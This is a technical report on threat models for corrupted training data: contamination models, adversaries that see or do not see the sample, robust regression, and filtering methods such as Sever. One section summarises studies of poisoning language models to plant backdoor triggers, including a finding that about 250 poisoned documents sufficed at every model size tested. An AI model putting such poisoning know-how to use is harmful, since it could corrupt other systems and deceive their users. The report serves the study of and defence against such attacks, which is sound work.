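# Threat models for corrupted training data: fixed and per-iteration adversaries in robust learning

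## What a threat model for corrupted training data specifies

Robust learning studies how to fit a model when an unknown part of the data is wrong, possibly because someone has tampered with it. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, and much of the early interest was in faulty measurements (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). A more recent worry is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a training set to make the model misbehave. No method can withstand an attacker who may change everything, so every guarantee comes with a threat model, which states what an adversary may corrupt, how much of it, when, and with what knowledge. Two training methods can both be proven robust to "10 per cent corruption" and still protect against very different adversaries. One might protect against someone who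 edited a tenth of the data before training began, and the other against someone who can interfere with a different tenth of the machines used for training at every step.

### Learning as minimising an expected loss

A learner has a parameter w, which may be a single number or, in a language model, billions of them. A loss function ℓ(w; x) measures how badly the model with parameter w does on the data point x. In least-squares regression, for example, the loss is the squared gap between the predicted and the observed value. The learner wants a parameter with a low expected loss,

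F(w) = E[ℓ(w; x)],

where the expectation runs over the true distribution of the data. It has only samples from that distribution, so it must estimate F or its slope from them. The excess risk of a learned parameter is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any parameter achieves. Many of the guarantees in this subject are upper bounds on the excess risk, or on the distance between the learned parameter and the best one.

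The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of slopes of F at w, and it points in the direction in which F rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way, again and again:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇F(w_t),

with η the step size. Since F is unknown, the learner uses a stochastic gradient instead, meaning the gradient of the loss on one sample or the average over a small batch. On clean data a stochastic gradient equals the true gradient on average. Its variance, σ², is the mean squared distance between the two (with several parameters, σ² stands for a bound on the variance in any one direction). Averaging n independent stochastic gradients cuts the variance to σ²/n, so the typical error falls like σ/√n.

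How much an error in the gradient matters depends on the shape of F. A function is strongly convex with constant m > 0 if, for all v and w,

F(v) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(v − w) + (m/2)‖v − w‖².

Such a function curves upward at least as much as a parabola. It has one minimum, and any point where its gradient is small is near that minimum. The losses of neural networks generally don't have this shape, and results about them often guarantee only a point where the gradient is small.

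Suppose F is strongly convex and smooth (its gradient changes gradually), and each gradient the learner uses is off by at most α. The University of Washington lecture notes *Robust optimization* (2025) give a short proof that gradient descent then ends within a constant multiple of α of the minimum. At each step, the learner has a set of gradients, some of them corrupted, and must estimate the mean of the clean ones. If it can do that to within α, it can train to within roughly α of the minimum.

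### What one bad point can do, and what a tenth of them can hide

Suppose ten readings of a quantity whose true value is 5 average exactly 5. If an adversary adds 5,000 to one of them, the average becomes 505. If it adds ten million, the average is off by a million. Collecting more readings only means the adversary has to make a larger change. With n readings, it can shift the average by Δ by changing one reading by nΔ, and there is no limit on the size of that change.

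The obvious fix is an estimator that ignores extremes, such as the median or the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest points and averages the rest. Either one prevents the reading of 5,005 from distorting the estimate, but an adversary who knows that extremes are ignored will choose plausible values instead.

Suppose the clean data have variance σ², and the adversary controls a fraction ε of the sample and places all its points at distance r on one side of the true mean. These points shift the mean by εr and add about εr² to the variance. As long as εr² is at most σ², the result looks like spread that the distribution could have had on its own. The largest r that meets this condition is σ/√ε, which shifts the mean by ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε.

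*Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (University of Washington, 2025) makes the argument exact with two distributions. Let σ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Under the first distribution, every data point is 0. Under the second, nine tenths of the points are 0 and one tenth are 1/√0.1, about 3.16, which gives a mean of 0.316 and a variance of 0.9. Both satisfy the assumption that the variance is at most 1. Suppose about a tenth of the points in a sample are 3.16 and the rest are 0. The sample could have come from the first distribution, if an adversary planted the points at 3.16, or from the second with no corruption. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer, and in at least one case that answer is wrong by at least 0.158, half the gap between the two means. The error that remains no matter how much data the learner collects or how long it trains is called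 the error floor.

A trimmed mean can achieve this order of error. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) analyses one that cuts the top and bottom 2ε of the points. If ε is below a quarter, its error is at most a constant times σ√ε + σ/√n with probability at least 9/10. By Chebyshev's inequality, only a small part of the clean data lies more than a few multiples of σ/√ε from the mean, so any corrupted point that survives the trimming also lies within about that distance. An ε fraction of such points can move the average by only about σ√ε. Trimming also removes some clean points, but an ε fraction of a distribution with variance σ² contributes at most σ√ε to the shift in its mean. The σ/√n term is ordinary sampling error and vanishes as n grows.

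This floor applies when the clean data are assumed only to have bounded variance. If they are Gaussian, their tails are so thin that a tenth of the points at 3.16 would stand out, and the median gets within about 2.5εσ of the true mean. The improvement is small at ε = 0.1 (0.25 against 0.32) but large at ε = 0.001 (0.0025 against 0.032). Bahng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Robust Statistics*, their notes on an MIT lecture, that with no assumption about the clean distribution, even 1 per cent corruption makes the mean unrecoverable. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the clean data as well as a description of the adversary.

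With many parameters, the smallest achievable error under bounded variance is still of order σ√ε, but it is harder to achieve. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error that grows like ε√d in d dimensions. The survey by Diakonikolas and Kane mainly covers the first fast algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension.

### Choices in describing the adversary

A threat model first specifies what the adversary may change. The adversary may be able only to add points, only to remove them, or to replace clean points with its own. Even an adversary that can only remove points can shift the mean by deleting the largest clean values, which leaves no false values to detect. In training spread over many machines, the adversary may alter the gradients that the machines send instead of the data.

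A threat model also specifies what the adversary sees. A sample-oblivious adversary chooses its corruption before the clean sample is drawn, while a sample-adaptive adversary chooses after seeing it. Theorists usually assume that both know the learning algorithm and the true distribution. If an adversary who cannot see the data is strictly weaker, keeping the training data secret is a partial defence, as Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*. Whether the adversary sees the data does not affect the number of samples needed to estimate the mean of a Gaussian, beyond constant factors, but they prove that it does affect the number needed to test whether the mean is zero.

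A threat model also specifies when the adversary must commit to its corruption. This is separate from what the adversary can see, because an adversary that sees everything may still have to move first. Someone who plants text on public web pages has to do it before the developer collects the pages, and cannot respond to whatever filter the developer then runs. Anthropic, the AI company, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. An adversary that intervenes during training can respond to what has already happened. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) models an adversary that observes each clean gradient as it appears, knows everything that happened earlier, and then decides whether to replace the gradient. It does not know only the randomness still to come.

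Training takes many steps, so a threat model must also specify whether the adversary may pick new targets along the way. Under fixed corruption, the same samples or machines are bad throughout, while under per-iteration corruption the adversary may choose again at each step. The difference is easy to overlook because a proof about a single step is the same in both cases. It comes from how the learner handles data. According to the University of Washington notes on optimisation, a learner that runs robust gradient descent can draw a new corrupted batch at every step or reuse one batch, in which case the clean gradients in that batch must behave well at every parameter the learner visits.

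### Budgets: a fraction or a count

Most of the theory states the adversary's budget as a corrupted fraction, written ε for samples and δ for machines. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* instead uses an absolute count, allowing the adversary to replace at most q of the T gradients in a training run. The two are equivalent for a dataset of fixed size, where 100 bad points in 1,000 are a tenth, but they differ when the dataset grows. In mean estimation, a fixed fraction leaves an error floor of σ√ε however much data is added, because the number of corrupted points grows with the dataset. Under a fixed count q, the corrupted fraction is q/n, so the corresponding error σ√(q/n) shrinks as n grows, at the same rate as ordinary sampling error. A fixed count is therefore a much milder budget for mean estimation.

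Language models complicate this, because the number of poisoned examples can matter far more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported the largest poisoning experiments up to that time. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The amount of clean text increased with model size, so in the main comparison the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much of it as the smallest. The attack failed with 100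 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens (word fragments) for the smallest model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Smaller experiments on further pretraining and on fine-tuning gave similar results.

This does not contradict the σ√ε argument. A share of 0.00016 per cent has a square root of about 0.0013, so by that argument such an adversary could move a robustly estimated mean by roughly a thousandth of σ. The theory bounds the increase in expected loss on clean data, and a trigger that almost never occurs in clean data can leave that loss nearly unchanged while the model misbehaves whenever someone types it. The fraction does matter when harm is measured by overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with larger shares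 of corrupted text and found that the loss of quality on clean text roughly follows a power of the poisoned fraction.

It is less clear how far the constant count extends. Anthropic's summary of the 2025 work left open whether it would hold for larger models and more complex behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that when a small model that uses software tools was fine-tuned, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harder behaviour during pretraining and found that the attack weakened sharply at lower poison rates and grew stronger with model size.

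Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of it had written for a user called Michael while under instruction to answer in German. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the new model answered in German to 72 per cent of the test prompts that mentioned Michael. They attribute this to the contrast the clean examples supply, which ties the German to the name. If so, the strength of this kind of attack also depends on the rest of the data, and neither the number nor the fraction of corrupted examples fully describes it.

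### Three adversaries and a running example

The rest of this report compares three adversaries. The first corrupts the dataset once, before training, and the learner then trains on it as intended. The other two corrupt workers, which are the machines or data sources that each send the learner a gradient in every round of training. A corrupted worker may send anything, and the literature calls it Byzantine when it may also choose its message knowing all the other workers' messages. The second adversary controls the same group of workers throughout training but may change their messages each round. The third may also choose a new group of workers each round.

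A very small problem shows the differences. A learner is estimating an unknown number θ. Each clean reading x equals θ plus noise, and the learner knows only that the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. If the learner's current guess is w and the loss is ½(w − x)², the expected loss is ½(w − θ)² plus a constant, so the excess risk is ½(w − θ)². The expected loss is strongly convex with m = 1. Its gradient is w − θ and a stochastic gradient is w − x, so the gradient noise has standard deviation σ = 1. If a fraction ε = 0.1 of the inputs is corrupt, σ√ε is about 0.316, and a guess that far from θ has an excess risk of 0.05.

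| Adversary | What it controls | What it may change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupts the data once | 100 of 1,000 readings | Nothing |
| Holds a fixed group of workers | The same 1 of 10 workers in every round | The messages |
| Holds a changing group of workers | Any 1 of 10 workers in each round | The messages and the choice of worker |

Within any single round, the two worker adversaries have the same power. Each controls one message in ten, which can be about 3.16 from the truth and still pass for noise. If the same worker is off by 3.16 in the same direction every round, the learner can detect it by averaging that worker's messages over many rounds. This doesn't work against an adversary that keeps changing workers, because no single worker's record stands out.

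## Corrupting the dataset once, with or without seeing it

In the running example, the adversary that corrupts the data once controls 100 of 1,000 readings. The example doesn't specify whether it added those readings or replaced clean ones, or whether it saw the clean readings before choosing its own. The standard contamination models differ mainly on these two points.

### Four contamination models

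The oldest model is Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The learner receives n independent draws from the mixture

(1 − ε)D + εQ,

where D is the true distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. Each reading has probability ε of coming from Q, so with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 readings, about 100 are corrupt, give or take 10. The adversary has to settle on Q before anyone draws the data, and it has no say in which readings are hit.

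A somewhat stronger adversary can replace D with any distribution D′ within total variation distance ε of it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Equivalently, D and D′ are within ε of each other if we can draw a pair of points, one from each, that differ with probability at most ε. Under Huber contamination, the adversary scales down all of D evenly and adds its own points, so every value keeps at least 1 − ε of its original probability. Under total variation contamination, it can remove probability ε from a single part of the distribution, for example by moving the highest tenth of the distribution to the bottom when ε = 0.1.

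Canonne and colleagues use a model of sample-oblivious contamination with correlated outliers. The adversary chooses εn positions in the dataset and their values, and clean draws then fill the rest. It still cannot see the clean data, but it can coordinate its own points. For instance, it could plant 100 values that sum to exactly zero, which 100 independent draws from a continuous Q would never do.

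Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects the whole clean sample and then replaces any εn points with arbitrary points. Learning theorists call this nasty noise.

| Model | What the adversary chooses | Sees the clean sample? | Clean data it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | One distribution for all planted points | No | A random share ε |
| Total variation contamination | Any distribution within ε of the true one | No | Any part of the distribution with probability up to ε |
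| Sample-oblivious, correlated outliers | All εn planted values together | No | A random share ε |
| Strong contamination | Any εn points and their replacements | Yes | Any εn points |

Huber contamination is the weakest of the four and strong contamination is the strongest. The other two are in between, and neither includes the other, since one adversary can remove clean data selectively and the other can coordinate its outliers. (The number of corrupted points is random in the first two models and fixed in the others, but in a large sample this hardly matters.)

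Some adversaries see only part of the dataset. Under malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the data arrive one point at a time. With probability ε, the adversary chooses the next point, knowing the earlier points but not the later ones.

### Adding points and removing them

Unlike Huber's adversary, which adds points, the subtractive adversary only removes them. If it sees the sample, it deletes up to εn points of its choice. Otherwise, it picks an event of probability 1 − ε, and the learner receives draws from D conditioned on that event.

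Removing samples can do damage that adding them can't. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* for learners that know a class of possible distributions and must approximately identify which one produced the data. They started with a class so rich that no finite sample suffices to learn it, then gave each distribution an extra point that carries a noticeable share of the probability and encodes which distribution it is. The new class is easy to learn because the learner only has to find the extra point. A subtractive adversary can erase that point, which leaves the learner with the original, unlearnable class.

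An adversary that adds points without seeing the sample can't do this to any learnable class. Ben-David and colleagues prove it with a learner that goes through every sufficiently large subset of the data, at least one of which contains no added points. The learner produces an estimate from each and uses a standard selection procedure to find a good one. This method takes far too long to be practical, but it shows that the corrupted data still contains enough information to learn from.

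The difference is much smaller when the learner only has to decide between two known distributions, p and q. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares the number of samples needed under Huber, subtractive and total variation contamination. The three numbers agree up to constant factors once the budget ε is rescaled. For example, total variation contamination at level ε is no harder than Huber contamination at level 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because a total variation adversary can make p and q produce identical data if they are at most 2ε apart, by moving each of them to the midpoint. A Huber adversary, which can't choose what to remove, can do so only if they are at most ε/(1 − ε) apart.

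### What seeing the sample might be worth

An algorithm is robust to a sample-oblivious adversary if, for every allowed corruption of the distribution, it succeeds on most samples. It is robust to a sample-adaptive adversary if, on most samples, it succeeds for every allowed corruption of that sample. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) asked when "for every" and "on most" can be swapped.

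Some algorithms, unless modified, are more vulnerable to an adversary that sees the dataset than to one that doesn't. One example is an algorithm that receives fair coin flips and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a million flips, it accepts about one time in a hundred. An adversary that must choose its corruptions before seeing the flips can barely change this rate, because the number of heads naturally varies by hundreds. An adversary that sees the flips can get either answer by changing at most 50 of them.

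Nobody would use that algorithm, but a standard one has the same weakness. Blanc and colleagues cite 2021 work by Deng and others on a method for selecting relevant features based on the Lasso, a common form of regression. The method often picks the wrong features when the adversary sees the data before adding points, but succeeds when the adversary doesn't.

Blanc and colleagues proved that, under additive contamination, an algorithm can be modified to do as well against the adversary that sees the sample as the original does against the one that doesn't. They also proved that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of bounded functions, do as well without modification. They conjectured that, for every type of corruption, it is enough to collect a larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random part of it.

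In the coin example, this works because the learner picks a million of the 100 million flips at random. The adversary can control the number of heads among all 100 million, but the number among the million picked again varies by hundreds, so the adversary can't control its remainder after division by 100.

### The subsampling theorem

Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove the conjecture in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. To cover all types of corruption at once, they describe each by a cost function ρ(x, y), the cost of changing a point x into y. Leaving a point unchanged has cost 0, and a change with infinite cost is forbidden. A sample-adaptive adversary may make any changes whose average cost over the sample is at most 1. The corresponding sample-oblivious adversary may replace D with any D′ whose draws can be paired with draws from D at an expected cost of at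 most 1.

If every change has cost 1/ε, an average cost of 1 allows the adversary to change a fraction ε of the points. The sample-adaptive adversary then corresponds to strong contamination, and the sample-oblivious one to total variation contamination. To model removal, replacing a point with a blank has cost 1/ε, and every other change is forbidden. In classification, if the adversary can change labels but not inputs, changing a label has cost 1/ε and changing an input has infinite cost.

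The theorem concerns any algorithm A that uses n points. The learner collects m points, which the adversary corrupts, then picks n of them at random without replacement and runs A on those. Consider any property of the output, such as "the estimate is more than 1 away from θ". Each adversary can raise the probability of that property to some maximum. The maximum for the sample-adaptive adversary against the subsampled algorithm is within τ of the maximum for the sample-oblivious adversary against A, provided that m is of order

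n⁴(ln k)²/τ⁴.

Here k is the largest number of values that any one point can take after corruption. It is 2 for removal, since the adversary either keeps or deletes each point, and also 2 for binary labels. For strong contamination, k is the number of possible data points, which may be very large, but only its logarithm matters. If each point takes 3,200 bits to write down, ln k is about 2,200.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset from the adversary doesn't add much robustness, and they advise practitioners who are unsure which model applies to try subsampling. The number of points their guarantee requires is polynomial but large. For an algorithm that uses 100 points, with k = 2 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 500 billion points, ignoring the constant. Subsampling a dataset of fixed size also increases the ordinary sampling error. Cutting the 1,000 readings in the running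 example to 100 would raise it from about 0.03 to 0.1.

Even after subsampling, a sample-adaptive adversary doesn't always look like a sample-oblivious one, so the most natural way to prove the theorem, showing that it does, fails. Suppose the adversary may change half of a set of fair coin flips. It can turn over the flips on whichever side came up less often, making the dataset all heads or all tails with equal probability. Two flips picked from this dataset always match, and half the time both are heads, which can't happen with independent draws from a single distribution.

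However, a mixture of two sample-oblivious adversaries can, with one always producing heads and the other always producing tails, both within the budget. A mixture is enough for the proof because if it makes the algorithm fail with some probability, at least one adversary in it does so with at least that probability. Blanc and Valiant therefore show that after subsampling, every sample-adaptive adversary is close to a mixture of sample-oblivious ones.

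The mixture is found by dividing the adversary's possible outputs into cases. Within each case, the n subsampled points must be nearly independent, and their distribution must be one that a sample-oblivious adversary is allowed to produce. If every possible dataset is its own case, the points are nearly independent, since picking n points from a known list of m is almost the same as drawing n points independently from that list. But their distribution may not be allowed, because when D is spread over a vast number of values, a distribution over only m of them is very far from D. If a single case covers every dataset, the distribution is allowed, but the points may depend on each other, as the two coin flips do.

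The solution is in between. A result from statistical physics and computer science called the pinning lemma shows that once a moderate number r of the points are known, small groups of the remaining points are close to independent. Each case is then one possible outcome for the r known points. Up to constants, the remaining dependence is

n√(ln k / r) + nr/m,

and the distance from an affordable distribution is about n√(r ln k / m). The second error grows with r because more known points mean more and rarer cases, and in a rare case the clean data may look unlike D. Setting r to about n² ln k/τ² brings the first term down to τ. The second error is then below τ once m reaches n⁴(ln k)²/τ⁴, which is the bound in the theorem.

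### Why the larger sample is sometimes necessary

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show this with a problem in which D is uniform over an unknown subset of M values and the learner must estimate the subset's size to within a constant factor. The natural method is to count matching pairs of draws. A sample of n draws from a subset of size s contains about n²/(2s) matching pairs, so a sample of order √s is enough to see some. If the subset has a million members, 10,000 draws contain about 50 matching pairs.

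An adversary that removes a tenth of the distribution before sampling changes this number only slightly. An adversary that sees the sample can delete one point from each matching pair, using 50 of its 1,000 allowed deletions. The sample then contains no repeats and could have come from a far larger set. The adversary can do this as long as n²/(2s) is below εn, which means n must be below 2εs, or 200,000 here. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about √M samples against the sample-oblivious adversary and about M against the sample-adaptive one.

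The dependence on the number of possible data points is also sometimes unavoidable. Blanc and colleagues had shown that under additive contamination, subsampling fails for some algorithms unless m grows with the logarithm of that number. This suggests that learning may fail against an adversary who sees the sample when the number is infinite, and *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) gives an example. The class with identifying points from Ben-David and colleagues is learnable when the adversary adds points without seeing the sample, but no number of samples is enough when the adversary sees it first.

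A subtractive adversary would delete the points that identify a distribution. Their additive adversary reverses this earlier attack by adding the points that a subtractive adversary would delete from a sample of some other distribution, so that the two samples look alike. This is consistent with the subsampling theorem because the theorem's bound is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived".

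### Testing whether a mean is zero

Canonne and colleagues study a testing problem in which the data are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction. The learner has to decide whether their mean is zero or has length at least α. Without corruption, it can do this with about √d/α² samples by checking whether the average of the data is unusually long.

If the adversary sees the sample, the number needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

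max( √d/α², dε²/α⁴ ).

If it has to commit in advance, with correlated outliers allowed, the number is

max( √d/α², dε³/α⁴, min( d^(2/3) ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α² ) ).

Both formulas assume that ε is well below α, since otherwise the test is impossible. Take d = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignore constants and logarithms. In the first formula, √d/α² is 100,000 and dε²/α⁴ is 1,000,000, so the learner needs about 1,000,000 samples. In the second, dε³/α⁴ is 10,000 and the minimum is taken over 215,000 and 1,000,000, so the learner needs about 215,000. Hiding the data from the adversary therefore reduces the required sample size by nearly four fifths.

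The saving comes from geometry. Let G be the sum of the clean vectors and B the sum of the corrupted ones. The test depends on the squared length of the total,

‖G + B‖² = ‖G‖² + 2 G·B + ‖B‖².

An adversary that sees the clean data knows the direction of G and can point B the same way or the opposite way. It can make G·B about as large as εn^(3/2)√d while each corrupted vector still looks ordinary. A mean of length α adds about α²n² to the squared length, so the test works only if α²n² is larger than εn^(3/2)√d, which requires n to be larger than about dε²/α⁴.

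An adversary that commits in advance must choose B before G exists. In a million dimensions, a fixed direction and a random one are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.001, so G·B stays small. The adversary can still make B unusually long, but the learner can check for that. An adversary that knows what the mean would be can also hide it by planting points with a component in the opposite direction. Those points lie unusually far out along the direction of the total, so the learner detects them by measuring the variance in that direction.

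Removing suspicious points can also invalidate the argument about perpendicular directions. If the learner looks at all the data and then discards some clean points, the remaining clean points are no longer independent of the corrupted ones. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by choosing the removal rule using one random part of the data and applying it to the rest.

This gap remains even if the sample-adaptive adversary may only add points, so it doesn't come from removing clean ones. Part of the difficulty may come from the adversary's ability to coordinate the outliers. Canonne and colleagues conjecture that fewer samples are enough under Huber contamination, where the corrupted points are independent. If they are right, about 100,000 samples would be enough at the numbers above.

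The advantage of secrecy probably disappears for any learner with realistic computing time. The method that needs only 215,000 samples includes a search that is infeasible in high dimensions. Canonne and colleagues also give a fast test, which needs about 1,000,000 samples and works even if the adversary sees them. They prove that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that includes many known fast methods, can't do better even under Huber contamination. This result fits earlier evidence from a different hard problem, finding a hidden cluster in a random network, but it doesn't cover all fast algorithms.

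### Why estimating a mean shows no such gap

In the running example, an adversary can plant points at 3.16 without seeing any readings, so Huber contamination is enough to produce the σ√ε floor. Seeing the readings raises the floor by at most a constant factor, because the trimmed mean's error bound holds however the adversary chooses its points.

In high dimensions, how much an adversary gains from seeing the data depends on how much noise is left in the sample average. With n samples in d dimensions, this noise has a length of about √(d/n). For a million dimensions and 215,000 samples, that is about 2.2, more than twenty times the length of the mean that the test is meant to detect. An adversary that sees the noise can exploit it. Estimating the mean to within α = 0.1, rather than testing whether it is zero, takes about d/α² samples, or 100 million, even without corruption. With that many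 samples, the noise has a length of only 0.1, and knowing its direction helps the adversary much less.

*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an adversary that sees the sample can move an estimate from its value on the clean data. For Gaussian data, any estimator that is as accurate as possible on clean samples can be moved by at least about ε + √(εd/n). With a million dimensions, 100 million samples and ε = 0.01, this is 0.02, well below the sampling error of 0.1. Even without an adversary, replacing a random 1 per cent of the data with fresh clean draws would move the estimate half as far.

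Testing between two known distributions p and q is closer to mean estimation than to mean testing. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the number of samples needed against a sample-adaptive adversary with budget ε lies between the numbers needed against sample-oblivious adversaries with budgets slightly below and slightly above ε. The margin can be any fixed percentage of ε, such as 1 per cent, so seeing the sample helps the adversary no more than a slightly larger budget would.

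But for some pairs of distributions, a tiny relative increase in the adversary's budget ε raises the number of samples needed by a polynomial factor. The learner also has to know ε quite precisely. In some cases, a test designed for a slightly smaller budget than the adversary has fails completely, and more data makes it worse. For this problem, an error in the assumed budget can matter more than whether the adversary saw the data.

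### Regression and the second meaning of "oblivious"

In regression, each data point has a vector of covariates x and a response y = x·β + noise, and the learner estimates β. Here "adaptive" and "oblivious" often describe how the corruption of a response relates to the covariates of the same point, rather than whether the adversary has seen the sample.

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "adaptive" in this sense. The covariates are clean and Gaussian. Each response has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution, which may depend on that point's covariates. The points are independent, so this adversary is sample-oblivious by the definitions above.

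Under Huber contamination of both covariates and responses, the best possible error in β is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so a floor of σε remains however much data the learner collects. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that with clean covariates, the best possible error is of order

σ( √(d/n) + ε/√(ln(nε²/d + e)) ),

which falls to zero as n grows, even if ε stays at a tenth. The improvement comes from points with large covariates. If x is a single number, an error of 1 in the response of a point at x = 5 changes the implied slope by only 0.2. The learner can therefore discard the points with small covariates and apply a robust method to the rest. This is the reverse of trimming.

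However, the floor shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows. With one covariate, ε = 0.1 and a million points, the logarithmic factor reduces the floor to about a third of its original size. Halving it again would take about 10¹⁸ points. In many dimensions the estimator also requires an infeasible search, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can beat σε by more than a constant factor.

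The improvement also depends on how the adversary may distribute its corruptions. To disguise a small change in the slope, it has to corrupt a larger share of the responses where the covariates are large, because the true and altered lines are further apart there. Diakonikolas and colleagues' main model caps that share at ε for every value of x, so the points with large covariates still reveal the slope. They show that the floor of σε returns if the cap applies only to the whole dataset and the adversary may choose which responses to corrupt. The adversary can do this without seeing the sample, by deciding in advance to corrupt more of the responses at large x.

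In the regression literature, "oblivious" contamination usually means noise that is independent of the covariates. This is much milder than contamination by an adversary who only has to commit to the corruption before the clean sample is drawn, and it allows guarantees that are impossible under any of the four models above. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a share c of the responses is exactly right and the rest have arbitrary errors added, independently of the covariates. With d covariates, about d/c samples are enough to recover the coefficients β exactly, even if c is far below a half. For example, with 100 covariates and nine tenths of the responses corrupt, about 1,000 samples are enough.

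A counting argument shows why. With Gaussian covariates, some wrong β always fits d of the points perfectly, but it will almost never fit any others. The true β fits all of the roughly cn clean points, so it fits the most points once cn exceeds d. Finding it this way requires searching an enormous number of subsets, and the known fast methods need about d/c² samples, or 10,000 in the example.

The argument depends on the errors being unrelated to x. If the adversary can set each corrupted response according to its covariates, it can make nine tenths of the data fit a different β perfectly, and the learner cannot tell which β is true. The adversary needs only a rule for computing y from x, so it can do this without any knowledge of the sample.

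In *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026) use a related term, "noise-oblivious", for an adversary in mean estimation. Their estimate converges to the true mean against this adversary even if a constant fraction of the data are outliers. An adversary that is only sample-oblivious can prevent this convergence.

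## One set of good samples for every parameter, or a different set for each

A learner needs only one robust estimate to find the mean of 1,000 readings, but it needs many to train a model, because each gradient step uses the mean gradient at the current parameter, and the samples' gradients change with the parameter. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that any fast robust mean estimator can supply these estimates, even for losses that aren't convex.

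In the running example, the repetition hardly matters. Each sample's gradient is w − x, so changing w shifts all the gradients by the same amount, and an outlier at one value of w is an outlier at every other. In regression, a point can be an outlier at one value of w but not at another. Suppose the model predicts y as wx, the true slope is 2, and the loss is ½(wx − y)², whose gradient is (wx − y)x. A clean point at x = 10, y = 20 has gradient 0 at w = 2 and −200 at w = 0. A corrupted point at x = 10, y = 0 has gradient 200 at w = 2 and 0 at w = 0. A learner that starts at w = 0 and looks for unusual gradients will flag the clean point and keep the corrupted one.

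A proof can assume that one large group of samples has ordinary gradients at every parameter, or only that each parameter has such a group, which may differ from one parameter to another. The choice affects the algorithm, how much data it needs and which adversaries the proof covers.

### Two conditions on a good set

Fix a parameter w. A set of samples is good at w if it contains at least (1 − ε)n of the n samples and their gradients at w meet two conditions:

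- Their mean is within order σ√ε of the true gradient ∇F(w).
- In every direction, their mean squared distance from ∇F(w) is at most of order σ².

The learner doesn't know which samples are in the set, so the first condition isn't enough on its own. The second condition gives it a way to search. As with planted readings, corrupted gradients can move the mean by much more than σ√ε only by adding noticeable variance in some direction. A filter finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes samples that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has variance much greater than σ².

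The remaining samples may still include about εn corrupted ones, but along any direction, the squared distances of these corrupted samples from the true gradient add up to at most about nσ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, k numbers whose squares add up to Q have a sum of at most √(kQ). Here k = εn and Q = nσ², so the distances add up to at most nσ√ε, and the corrupted samples shift the mean by at most σ√ε.

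A good set can leave out some clean samples. If clean gradients are occasionally huge, dropping the few largest keeps the variance down. The samples dropped may depend on the parameter w.

### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, describe a method that adds a filter to an ordinary training procedure. Their adversary uses strong contamination, replacing any εn samples after inspecting them all. The method, also called Sever, works as follows:

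1. Train on the remaining samples in the usual way to get a parameter w.
2. Compute each sample's gradient at w and subtract the average gradient from it. This is called centring.
3. Find the top singular direction of the centred gradients, which is the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the average score is below a constant multiple of σ², stop and return w. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, remove every sample that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

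Corrupted samples can move the fitted parameter far only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. Suppose θ = 5 in the running example and the adversary sets 100 of the 1,000 readings to 25. The first fit is the average of all 1,000, which is 7. Clean readings have gradients near 2 and an average score of about 5, while the corrupted ones have gradients of −18 and scores of 324. The average score across all readings is about 37, far above σ² = 1. A random threshold between 0 and 324 removes all 100 corrupted readings and, on average, about 14 clean ones, so the second fit is close to 5.

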